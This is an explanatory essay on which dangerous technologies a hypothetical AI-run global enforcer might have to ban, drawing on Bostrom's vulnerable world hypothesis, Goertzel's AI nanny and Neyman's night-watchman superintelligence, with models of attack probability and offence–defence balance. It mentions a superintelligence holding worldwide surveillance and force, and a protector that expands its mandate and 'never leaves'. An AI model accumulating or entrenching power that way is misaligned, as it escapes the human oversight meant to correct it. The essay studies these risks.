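# Which Dangerous Technologies Other Than AI a Global Enforcer Might Have to Ban After Advanced AI

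## What a post-AI enforcer is and why it might ban technologies

A post-AI enforcer is a hypothetical worldwide authority, made possible by advanced artificial intelligence (AI), whose only job is to suppress a short list of technologies and activities, called its prohibition list. Philosophers and AI researchers have described versions of it since the early 2000s, mostly because they expect some future inventions to be too dangerous for national law to contain.

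Whoever sets up an enforcer has to list the technologies that nobody on Earth may build. If the list omits a technology that lets a handful of people kill hundreds of millions, the enforcer has no authority to stop them. If it includes a useful technology, everyone loses it, and there is no country outside the ban where people could learn what they are missing. An enforcer would presumably have to block rival AI systems, since those could overpower it. What else it should ban is much less settled.

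### Singletons, nannies and night watchmen

In *What is a Singleton?*, Nick Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. It could be a world government, either democratic or dictatorial, but it could also be a sufficiently powerful machine or even a moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else. Any of these singletons could solve global coordination problems such as arms races.

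One of Bostrom's examples, which comes close to the enforcer, is a superintelligent machine that might run a singleton so lightly that people would hardly notice it from day to day. It would act only as a "subtle enforcer" of background conditions such as security. Bostrom cautions against assuming that it would micromanage and expand its own powers, as large human bureaucracies tend to do. The danger is that a singleton might turn out badly. When a single state adopts a ruinous policy, its people can emigrate, its rivals can overtake it and its reformers can point to better-run neighbours. None of these remedies would be available against a bad singleton or a mistaken global ban, which is one reason to keep the list of banned technologies short.

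In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) proposed an AI nanny somewhat more intelligent than humans, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. It would aim to hold off the Singularity, a runaway advance of AI and other technology, until people had worked out how to make it go well. Its builders would give it fixed goals: to prevent the development of technologies that threatened its work, to avoid actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them, and to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number Goertzel admits is somewhat arbitrary.

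The nanny would do much more than enforce bans, because Goertzel also wants it to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. Its bans would mostly be temporary, since one premise of his 2011 argument is that very long constraints on new technology are undesirable. *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012), a later journal article, allows for a version that would prevent the Singularity forever. But the argument for a nanny is mainly an argument for delay, so a permanent list of banned technologies needs further justification.

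Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon also raised a technical objection, according to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*. They suggested that programming a safe nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of "Friendly AI", meaning an AI that can be trusted to keep goals that are good for humans. Goertzel had already dismissed the idea that a nanny would be harder to build than a Friendly AI that improves itself. This does not fully answer the objection, because a nanny could be easier to build and still require solving most of the same problems. Anyone drafting a list of prohibited technologies has to assume that someone has overcome this difficulty.

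A more recent and narrower proposal, Eric Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025), borrows from political theory the night-watchman state, which protects people from violence and theft, keeps its monopoly on force and does little else. An artificial superintelligence (ASI) would do the same job among countries. It would stop invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the construction of comparably powerful AI systems that are not aligned with it, but leave ordinary murders to national police. A consensus of the major powers could change its duties or retire it. Neyman later adds the duties of preventing premature claims to outer space and extortion in negotiations between countries, and anyone drafting a narrow mandate should expect similar pressure to expand it.

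Unlike a world government, an enforcer would not tax, spend, settle borders or legislate on whatever its members put before it. Neyman's watchman would leave countries free to form a world government later, provided nobody coerced them. But even with a narrow mandate, an authority that can stop any state from building a forbidden weapon must be able to overcome any state that tries. Goertzel conceded that a nanny would "sort of" require a world government, because either one party would have to impose the nanny or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate far more closely than they did at the time.

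### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known argument for such an authority comes from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck because technology policy has not been especially careful. People cannot un-invent a technology, so a single black ball could be enough to destroy civilization.

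To show what such a technology might look like, Bostrom retells the history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. It later turned out that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. In Bostrom's counterfactual, "easy nukes", anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Szilard would want to keep this secret, but he could hardly persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why. If the US government closed every physics department, the expelled physicists would wonder why, and some would guess right. Scientists abroad would make the discovery on their own. Governments could try to confiscate the materials, but glass and metal are everywhere. In Bostrom's optimistic ending, many cities are destroyed, and the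 survivors live without glass or electricity under constant surveillance and police raids. In the pessimistic ending, society breaks down until nobody can build a bomb.

The real ban on spreading nuclear weapons is much easier to enforce than an imaginary ban on easy nukes would be, because inspectors can watch for a scarce material, whereas with easy nukes they could only watch people.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

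- Police cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99% of the population strongly opposes what they are doing.
- No mechanism reliably solves coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have widely differing motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

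Bostrom defines civilizational devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50% that lasts for over a decade. As a share of population, that death toll is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. He set the threshold below human extinction because he wanted to know when the harm would outweigh reasonable objections to intense surveillance or global rule, and a disaster well short of extinction would outweigh them.

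Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability, according to how the damage comes about:

- A Type-1 vulnerability is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. Easy nukes is the model case. The more harm a single incident does, the harder it can be to bring about and still qualify.
- A Type-2a vulnerability gives powerful actors, usually states, both the ability to devastate civilization and an incentive to do it. Bostrom's example is a Cold War in which whichever side struck first would have escaped retaliation.
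- In a Type-2b vulnerability a great many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage, and the total is devastating. Bostrom imagines a climate far more sensitive to greenhouse gases than the real one.
- A Type-0 vulnerability is a hidden risk in a technology that well-meaning people decide to use, and they devastate civilization by accident. The illustration is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the planet into an exotic form of matter.

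Accidents of the last kind are hard to rule out by calculation. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test in 1954. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons but got 15, and the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation.

A prohibition list works best against Type-1 and Type-2a vulnerabilities, where somebody builds or uses an identifiable thing and stopping them prevents the harm. It works poorly against a Type-2b problem such as emissions, which build up slowly. As Bostrom observes, it does not matter if a few polluters evade the rules. For a Type-0 vulnerability, nobody knows what to ban until it is too late, although an enforcer could require a review before certain experiments.

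Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he adds that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He does not judge whether the benefits of stronger policing and global governance outweigh their dangers, which include despotism. His argument supports a fairly specific capacity to suppress, very reliably, a few activities that nearly everyone condemns, and to settle disputes between states where failure would mean devastation. An enforcer with a short list of banned technologies fits that description fairly well, except that the list would cover only the black balls its drafters thought of. Bostrom says that a general defence against surprises would require real-time surveillance of everyone, and he regards targeted controls as partial protection.

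### Why AI raises the question now

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less, which would mean drawing from the urn much faster. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. On trends measured in early 2025, the research labour available from AI was growing at least 25-fold a year, because the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold and the stock of hardware for running models was growing about 2.5-fold. Once AI systems together match the output of human researchers, the growth rate of total research effort would jump towards the AI rate.

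MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that making a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to rise about 600-fold over the ten years, because research gets harder as a field matures and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts. They raise the requirement to roughly 10,000-fold because laboratory equipment and physical experiments would slow progress. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human research effort.

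The margin is wide, but it depends on AI reaching that parity and on abundant thinking making up for slow experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the conclusion more likely than not. They expect progress to accelerate most in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology, and less in drug development. That pattern is worrying because medicine may not keep pace with the misuse of biology.

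Institutions would not speed up to match technological progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if the twentieth century had run ten times faster, the first atomic bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project began, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Governments have usually learned to regulate a technology by living with it for years. A drafter who waits for that experience may face several dangerous technologies at once.

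MacAskill and Moorhouse name four dangerous technologies. New bioweapons could be deadlier than any natural plague. Swarms of tiny armed drones could be cheaper to build than to defend against. Nuclear arsenals could grow vastly larger if automated industry multiplied the world's output. The fourth is atomically precise manufacturing (APM), which means building objects by guiding reactive molecules into exact positions. APM could in principle make medicines and computer chips, but also these three kinds of weapons and some new ones.

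AI could help bring about the enforcer as well as the technologies it might ban. MacAskill and Moorhouse think explosive growth would make global government more likely, either because one country or coalition outgrows all the rest or because the major powers agree to manage the upheaval together. They add that such a government's constitution could last for an extremely long time. A list of banned technologies written in haste during the upheaval might be very hard to amend.

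### Relinquishment or defence

People were listing technologies to restrict well before modern AI. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called for limits on genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He worried that engineered organisms and microscopic robots, unlike bombs, could copy themselves. He also thought that knowledge alone might be enough to cause mass destruction with these technologies, whereas earlier weapons of mass destruction had needed rare materials or large facilities. The only realistic remedy he saw was "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and even the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He was encouraged by the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons and by the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons.

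Joy's list is far too broad to use as a list of prohibitions. Genetics alone covers new crops and cures for disease, and Joy acknowledged the promise of all three fields. He was also wrong about timing. He thought the breakthrough to molecular assemblers, the machines central to APM, was quite likely within 20 years, yet in 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse were still discussing APM as a future possibility. His remarks on verification have held up better. He wrote that checking whether people have given something up is as difficult as telling the forbidden activity from similar legitimate ones, and that commercial technologies make this much harder than nuclear weapons did.

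In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) replied that these developments were inevitable and that the right response was ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Goertzel doubted that either man's answer would work without an enforcer. Kurzweil had also suggested relinquishing selected technologies, but Goertzel doubted that regulators could keep up without an AI nanny to guide and enforce the selection. Under broad relinquishment, if the United States gave up a field, China and Russia would probably treat it as an opportunity. An enforcer would remove that obstacle, leaving the question of which technologies, if any, deserve a ban.

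Some dangerous technologies may have to be suppressed permanently. Bostrom considers a vulnerability closed once people can affordably stop the technology from causing unacceptable damage. If no such protection is possible, the world stays vulnerable for as long as the technology remains within reach, and he suggests that nuclear weapons may be an example. Joy went further and rejected defensive shields altogether, arguing that they would come too late or be as dangerous as the technologies they guarded against. For instance, a nanotechnological "immune system" for the planet might attack the living world it was supposed to protect.

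The opposing view is that AI-enabled defence, meaning protective technology that AI helps to invent, build or run, will make most bans unnecessary. The research boom that yields new weapons could also yield better ways to detect and block them. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to start early on protection against pathogens, with measures such as germ-killing ultraviolet lighting and stockpiles of protective equipment. They still expect the yearly risk of global catastrophe to be significantly higher for many years. Faster research does not guarantee that defences will keep ahead of weapons, and even a technology that can eventually be defended against might need a ban until those defences are ready.

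## How to test whether a technology belongs on the list

Some dangerous technologies might need a permanent ban, some a temporary one until defences catch up, and most no ban at all. A drafter can sort them by asking five questions about each candidate:

1. How much harm does one incident do?
2. How many people could cause such an incident once AI supplies the expertise?
3. How much of the harm would mature defences absorb?
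4. Could an enforcer police a ban at a bearable cost?
5. What benefits would the ban forfeit?

These questions are a synthesis of the literature. Most of the material comes from Bostrom, and his critics give reasons to doubt some of the answers. The questions about harm and numbers test whether a technology is dangerous enough to consider, and those about defences, policing and benefits test whether a ban is the right response.

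### How often an attack would succeed

The expected number of successful attacks per year is N × m × s, where N is the number of people able to make an attempt, m is the share of them who would try in a given year, and s is the chance that an attempt succeeds. If the attackers act independently and the rate stays constant, the chance of at least one successful attack in T years is 1 − e^(−NmsT).

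Suppose 10,000 people can carry out an attack, each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year, and every attempt succeeds. The expected number of attacks is then 0.01 a year, or one per century, and the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. Now suppose AI gives the ability to 10 million people, but only a tenth of their attempts succeed. The expected number of successful attacks is then one a year.

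*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses a similar model to estimate how long civilizations with advanced technology survive, on Earth or elsewhere. The model multiplies the number of people able to end civilization by the yearly chance that each of them does so. Sotos warns that technologies such as biotechnology may give thousands or millions of people the power to end civilization, which only a small number have had so far.

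The value of m is also hard to estimate. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that no punishment would deter. That share implies about 8,000 people worldwide, but m is a yearly rate, and they would not all attack in the same year. If each made one attempt in an adult life of 40 years, m would be one in 40 million. The table shows how much the value of m matters.

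| People able (N) | Share who try each year (m) | Chance of success (s) | Expected successes a year | Chance of at least one in a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 | 0.01 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 40 million | 1 | 0.00025 | 2.5% |
| 200,000 | 1 in 40 million | 1 | 0.005 | 39% |
| 10 million | 1 in 40 million | 0.1 | 0.025 | 92% |
| 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 0.1 | 1 | over 99.99% |

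If 10,000 people have the ability, an attack is probable at the higher value of m and unlikely at the lower one. If 10 million people have it, an attack within the century is very likely at either value. A drafter can therefore be quite unsure about human motives and still expect an attack, provided AI spreads the ability widely enough.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, reasoned much the same way in a January 2026 essay excerpted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He would bet against a biological attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he worries about the risk "added up across millions of people" and several years. He also thinks AI would help unskilled and disturbed people the most. If such people are more inclined to mass murder than trained biologists, AI would raise m as well as N.

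AI could also change who the likely attackers are. *Who Should We Fear More*, a mathematical model of biological risk, treats an attack as a chain of steps that must all succeed. When the chain is long, powerful actors such as governments are the most likely culprits, even though weak actors far outnumber them. As the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly overtake them. In a made-up example, a well-funded team completes each step 95% of the time and an amateur 50%. The team succeeds at ten steps in a row 60% of the time and the amateur 0.1%. With only three steps, the figures are 86% and 12.5%. The team's advantage shrinks from about 600-fold to sevenfold, and a hundred times as many amateurs would more than make up for it.

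When one step is much harder than the others, s depends mostly on that step. For example, an AI system that explains everything else is little help to someone who cannot get a scarce material. A drafter therefore needs to know which step is hardest before judging how much AI would increase the danger.

The same formula applies to states, but with very different numbers. Bostrom cites one estimate that the United States and the Soviet Union had a less than even chance of avoiding nuclear war. Over the 42 years in which both had the bomb, that implies a risk of war of at least 1.6% a year, or 0.8% for each state. This is thousands of times higher than any plausible value of m for individuals, although Bostrom notes that other scholars, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, think the probability was very low throughout. Either way, a drafter who thinks only about lone killers will miss Type-2a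 vulnerabilities. Al Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and the biosecurity researcher Cassidy Nelson, who similarly complain that the focus on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" leaves threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined".

The formula also leaves out how people react to one another. Bostrom expects that after a nuclear explosion destroyed one city, the idea would be widespread, which would raise m. Governments would also respond, which would lower s. If an attack takes five people, N has to count teams, and the members have to find and trust one another without alerting the police. The arithmetic is precise enough to distinguish a rate of one attack a year from one in ten thousand years, but not one in 50 years from one in 100.

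### How much harm one attack does

Bostrom's threshold of 15% of the world's people is now about 1.2 billion deaths. A weapon that kills a million people each time would have to succeed about 1,200 times to reach it, while a pathogen that kills more than 1.2 billion would have to succeed only once.

Bostrom contrasts two imaginary technologies. With "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people working for a year can produce one bulky nuclear device with a yield of a few kilotons. He thinks this might fall just short of a Type-1 vulnerability, because the great majority of cities could escape destruction. With "moderately easy bio-doom", a similar team working for a year can produce a biological agent that can kill billions after a single release. He thinks this would probably destroy civilization within a few years.

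Suppose one team a year succeeds in each case, and every nuclear device kills a million people, which is a high estimate for a yield of a few kilotons. The nuclear attacks would take 1,200 years to reach the threshold, and births would replace the dead long before then. We would expect the biological attack within about a year. For the nuclear devices to cross the threshold in a decade, teams would have to succeed 120 times a year. The original "easy nukes" scenario is similar, since Bostrom expects hundreds of people to destroy at least one city each.

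The figure of 1,200 is probably too high. A long economic collapse would also meet Bostrom's threshold, and the loss of a few hundred major cities might well cause one through panic, flight and the breakdown of trade. But even if 100 attacks were enough, an attacker would still need a hundred times as many successes with nuclear devices as with the pathogen.

Average deaths per year can hide the difference between a recurring harm and a rare catastrophe. A weapon that kills a million people once a year and a pathogen that kills 1.2 billion once every 1,200 years on average have the same expected toll. Civilization could adapt to the weapon, and police could learn from each attack. The pathogen has an 8% chance of devastating civilization in any given century, and there would be no earlier attack to learn from. A permanent worldwide ban is easier to justify for the pathogen because ordinary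 law enforcement improves by learning from its failures.

### Why shrinking the apocalyptic residual achieves so little

Governments might try to lower m directly, by treating mental illness or drawing people away from violent ideologies. But Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5% or 10%.

Nobody knows how destructive the next black ball will be. Let R be the size of the residual, and K the number of its members who would have to attack to devastate civilization. Devastation follows if K is no larger than R. K is 1 for a doomsday pathogen and about 1,200 for a weapon that kills a million people. Bostrom suggests a prior for K that is roughly uniform on a logarithmic scale, so K is about as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000.

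If K could be anything from 1 up to a maximum above R, the chance that K is no larger than R is log R divided by the log of that maximum. Halving R subtracts log 2 from the numerator, so the risk falls by a proportion of log 2 / log R, whatever the maximum is. With R at 8,000, that is 0.30 / 3.90, or about 8%. Bostrom does not show his working, but a residual of a thousand people gives 10% and a residual of a million gives 5%, which matches his range.

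By the same formula, cutting the number of people who are both willing and able by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the risk by about 77%. Persuasion is unlikely to achieve a cut that large, but taking away a material or machine that every attacker needs might. This is the main argument for a ban over gentler measures.

The argument applies to inventions nobody has yet identified. For a particular technology, a drafter has some idea of K, and the benefit of a smaller residual depends on the case. The benefit can be large when only a few people are able to attack. In the example with 10,000 able people, halving m reduces the chance of an attack within a century from 63% to 39%. Bostrom makes a similar exception for the first years of a new technology, when perhaps only specialists in a certain kind of laboratory can use it and screening job applicants could reduce the risk noticeably.

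### What the record of few attacks implies

If motives were as common as these examples imply, we might expect more attacks by now. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* describes a Swiss project in which participants from the life sciences pointed out that many molecular biology tools had been available for years, but research had been misused on a large scale only once, in the anthrax letters of 2001. Most rated the risk of misuse as very low compared with other criminal or terrorist threats.

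A record of few attacks could mean that very few people want to attack (low m) or that attacks are very hard to carry out (low s). AI could quickly raise the chance of success, whereas people's motives probably change more slowly. The past is therefore a poor guide if the difficulty of attacks has kept the world safe, but more reassuring if a lack of motive has.

*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that technological limits have prevented catastrophes so far, and that large numbers of people and groups would be motivated to cause one if the technology were widely available. Bostrom's evidence supports this view, since both Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda sought biological and nuclear weapons and would probably have used them. But two organizations over several decades show only that m is above zero, not that it is large.

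Suppose that 200,000 people had been able to devastate civilization for the past 25 years, with m at one in a million and s at 1. The expected number of successes would be 5, and the chance of seeing none would be less than 1%. Since there have been none, at least one of those assumptions is almost certainly wrong. With only 10,000 able people, however, the chance of seeing none would be 78%, even though the chance of disaster within a century would be 63%. A clean record of 25 years is therefore very little evidence against a risk of that size.

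Failed and foiled attempts would be more informative than successes, because they are evidence about m alone. If the anthrax letters were the only attempt by 200,000 able people in 25 years, m would be about one in 5 million, though this estimate is extremely rough. The letters were not an attempt to devastate civilization, which suggests a lower m, while attempts that were abandoned or kept secret suggest a higher one. The estimate falls between the two values in the table, so the record gives no strong reason to dismiss either.

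### Whether destruction is really getting easier

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making individuals more dangerous. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), he complained that he had never seen a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, computer hacking or financial crashes. His post quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than one could 2,000 years ago. It also quotes the futurist Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage that small actors could do. Sandberg had plotted an index of the theoretical lethality of weapons, which rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed big support teams.

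This evidence counts against the claim that the danger has been rising steadily. It is weaker against the claim that AI will break the trend, because AI might do much of the support team's work, though it would not replace everything the team needs. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculates that one type of American thermonuclear bomb cost only about $8,000 per kiloton of yield in 2023 dollars, including research and testing. Evidently nuclear weapons are rare because their materials are scarce and guarded, not because explosive power is expensive. For each candidate technology, a drafter should therefore ask whether past safety depended on scarce expertise, which AI can supply, or on something it cannot.

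Hanson also worries about relying too heavily on governance for extreme scenarios. Lawyers say that "bad cases make bad law", and Hanson suspects that policy built around unlikely catastrophes goes wrong in the same way. For every remote scenario that calls for more governance, someone can imagine another in which governance is itself the catastrophe, and the two are very hard to weigh against each other. Existing institutions may handle such scenarios especially badly, and Hanson suggests studying the policy response to extreme predictions about nanotechnology as an example. Bostrom says little about the dangers of stronger governance because he regards them as well known. Hanson replies that anyone looking for unfamiliar benefits of stronger governance should also look for unfamiliar harms.

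This is a good reason to keep speculative candidates off a permanent list. It does not rule out a ban when the mechanism of harm is well understood, because the drafter is then comparing two dangers that each have some evidence behind them. But a drafter who considers the worst possible pathogen should also consider how bad the enforcer could be.

### Whether anyone can recognize a black ball in advance

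People know a good deal about what they are trying to invent, and nobody could write a prohibition list if inventions came out of an urn at random. *A toy model for technological existential risk*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, takes the urn metaphor literally and applies Laplace's law of succession, a rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. After n white balls in a row, the chance that the next is black is 1/(n + 2), and the chance of at least one black ball in the next n draws is about a half. If AI brought as many inventions in the coming century as in all of history, the model would therefore put the risk at about 50%. It would give the same estimate whether the inventions were kitchen gadgets or viruses, which is hard to believe.

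Bostrom accepts this and suggests several changes to the metaphor. The balls might have textures that give a clue to their colour. Elastic bands might join some of them, so that pulling out one drags others along. The urn would be tall and narrow, because some inventions have to come before others. Many prospectors would reach in at once.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks fixes of this kind do not go far enough. His paper *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* proposes identifying the dangerous technologies in advance and leaving them undeveloped. Engineers develop technologies through many steps of testing and improvement, and they can usually explain each step in terms of existing technologies. In principle, then, researchers could map possible technologies, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, and mark the dangerous branches before anyone reaches them. Ćirković compares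 the map to a mechanic's mental picture of a car, which is good enough for repairs without describing every part.

Ćirković concedes that the map might be too complex to draw, and answers mainly by listing other things that experts wrongly declared impossible, which is not very strong evidence that the whole map is feasible. But a prohibition list has to cover only the branches where people already understand the science well enough to see the danger, even if they cannot yet build the technology.

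Nielsen explains why such a map might still miss a black ball. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and deserts of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants would hardly know what fire is, because carbon dioxide normally puts fires out. But burning magnesium is hot enough to break carbon dioxide down and release oxygen, so a small fire could spread across the planet. This would seem absurd to the inhabitants until they understood the chemistry, and then anyone could start such a fire. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but he only needs the example to show that an easy way to cause a catastrophe can stay hidden until science advances far enough to reveal it.

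Nielsen only partly accepts the argument that an easy catastrophe, if possible, would already have happened by accident. Even a few kinds of molecule can be arranged in so many ways that nature has tried only a tiny share of them in billions of years. People who design weapons use theory to decide where to look instead of searching at random. Because the theory has to come first, a drafter gets some warning, though it may be short if AI does both the theorizing and the searching.

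Nielsen thinks the vulnerable world hypothesis cannot be tested in the usual way, because it concerns all possible future technologies and the societies in which they appear. Knowledge can still make it more or less plausible. He contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", the view that even with weak policing and weak global governance, it is extremely unlikely that any set of capabilities will make the end of civilization nearly inevitable. He thinks many people take this for granted because it was a reasonable belief when even medium-scale destruction was very difficult. A drafter does not have to choose between the two hypotheses, because a single technology that passes all five questions is enough to justify a list.

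### What a ban has to be worth

Even if a technology looks bad on both harm and numbers, defences might make a ban unnecessary. If they prevented 99% of the deaths from a pathogen that would otherwise kill 1.2 billion people, each release would kill 12 million, and attackers would need 100 successful releases to reach the threshold. The pathogen would still be an appalling weapon, but it would resemble moderately easy nukes more than bio-doom.

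*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, another Effective Altruism Forum essay, argues for speeding up technology in general because faster progress also brings antidotes sooner. A commenter replied that discovering an antidote is not the same as deploying it, since a defence may have to work everywhere all the time against a weapon that attackers may need to use only once, in one place. The essay's author answered that the outcome depends on relative costs, giving the example of a virus that costs $5 per infection, which might call for vaccines at $1 a dose or masks at 50 cents each. Both points are sound, so this test should count the harm that remains after people have paid for the defences and put them in place.

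Bostrom lists three things that affect how hard a technology is to police: how long it takes to use destructively, how visible the preparations are, and whether anyone can tell them apart from activities that should stay legal. A slow, conspicuous project that doesn't resemble any legal activity is relatively easy to stop. If the project is quick, easy to hide, and looks like legal activity, the enforcer would have to watch everybody. Bostrom calculates that this would take less than 1% of world GDP if surveillance cost about $140 per person a year. That is affordable, so the main drawbacks are lost privacy and the risk of tyranny.

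Surveillance might also create more attackers if it became oppressive. Ćirković argues that the apocalyptic residual can grow because totalitarian rule radicalizes some of those who live under it. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death. Ćirković illustrates the effect with fiction and does not measure it, but the formula can be used to compare it with the benefits of policing. If policing cut s to a tenth and doubled m, attacks would still fall by 80%. If it cut s by only a third and doubled m, there would be a third more attacks than with no policing.

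As for forfeited benefits, Bostrom thinks that stopping all technological development would itself be an existential catastrophe. A narrow ban can forfeit little. He would discourage research into using lasers to enrich uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear energy could hardly make up for easier access to weapons material. He also sees little benefit in amateur genetic engineering, and gives glow-in-the-dark house plants as an example of what it offers. But he also describes a "bleeding world hypothesis", that the world is already losing a great deal of value every year, for instance because people are dying of old age. If a banned field would have led to cures, the ban would harm the people who needed them, and the number harmed would grow each year it lasted.

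The five answers can rule some technologies out, but they do not add up to a score, because nobody knows how to weigh liberty, medical progress and the survival of civilization against one another. An enforcer does not need to ban a weapon that could only ever do local damage, since national police can deal with it. Listing a technology that no one can police would achieve little and might even draw attention to it. Nielsen observes that naming a dangerous possibility is sometimes almost enough to bring it about, and that early warnings about AI seem to have inspired several people to found AI companies. The strongest candidates for a permanent ban are technologies where one or a few successes would devastate civilization, even mature defences would do little, and people can give the technology up without losing much else.

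## When better defence can replace a ban

If people can protect themselves well enough to live with a dangerous technology, nobody needs to ban it. Unlike a ban, protection leaves everyone free to use the technology, and it still works after someone has evaded the police. Whether protection can be good enough depends largely on the offence–defence balance, which compares what an attacker must spend to do harm with what a defender must spend to prevent it. If an attacker needs $3 million to overcome every $1 million of defences, the balance favours the defender by three to one.

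### Why extra spending can help attackers first and defenders later

A single ratio like this is accurate only if the balance stays the same however much the two sides spend. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that it often changes. If a country builds a wall along half its border, an invader can go round the end, so the wall achieves little. Doubling the wall's length covers the whole border and makes the wall far more than twice as effective.

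Their model of cyberattacks works in a similar way. A piece of software contains N flaws. The attacker looks for flaws to exploit, and the defender looks for flaws to repair. Each finds them at random, one per unit of effort, until none are left. If the attacker's effort is A and the defender's is D, with neither above N, the attacker can expect to find A × (N − D)/N flaws that the defender has missed. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

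| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share of flaws the defender misses | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 30% | 2.1 |
| 9 | 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

When attacker and defender both put little effort into searching for software flaws, they mostly find different ones, so the attacker gains if both search harder. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, searching harder helps the defender, because fewer unrepaired flaws are left for the attacker to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. Better AI tools have the same effect as extra effort on both sides, so they could make software less safe for a while and then much safer.

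Attacks also take more effort as the defender finds more flaws. When the defender has found five of the ten flaws, an attacker needs two units of effort to expect to find one usable flaw. When the defender has found nine, the attacker needs ten units. Once the defender has found all ten, no amount of effort will give the attacker a usable flaw.

The model leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep adding, which defenders must find faster than they appear. It also assumes that the attacker and defender find flaws independently. If both used similar AI tools, they would probably find many of the same flaws, which would help the defender. If both found the same five, the attacker would have none left to use.

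Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the same pattern in any conflict that meets four conditions: the defender can hold any point it fully protects; with enough spending, it can fully protect every point; with less spending, it leaves gaps to exploit; and the attack fails overall if it fails at every point. They doubt that a warship could ever fully protect every point against missiles, because its interceptors would get in one another's way. They leave attacks with pathogens to future research, so a drafter can use their theory to work out what to ask about biological weapons, but not to answer those questions.

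### Defensive acceleration

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, makes the best-known political argument for relying on defence. The name stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Buterin wants to speed up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software, without giving more power to central authorities.

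Buterin thinks these goals support each other. Where defence is easy, as in Switzerland, he says communities can look after themselves and have little need of a protector. Where defence is hard, he expects a war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest. A world that favours attackers is always at risk of catastrophe or of a protector who takes charge and never leaves, as an enforcer could easily do.

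A central authority can also create the danger. Buterin points out that research funded by major governments may have caused the Covid-19 pandemic, and complains that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne.

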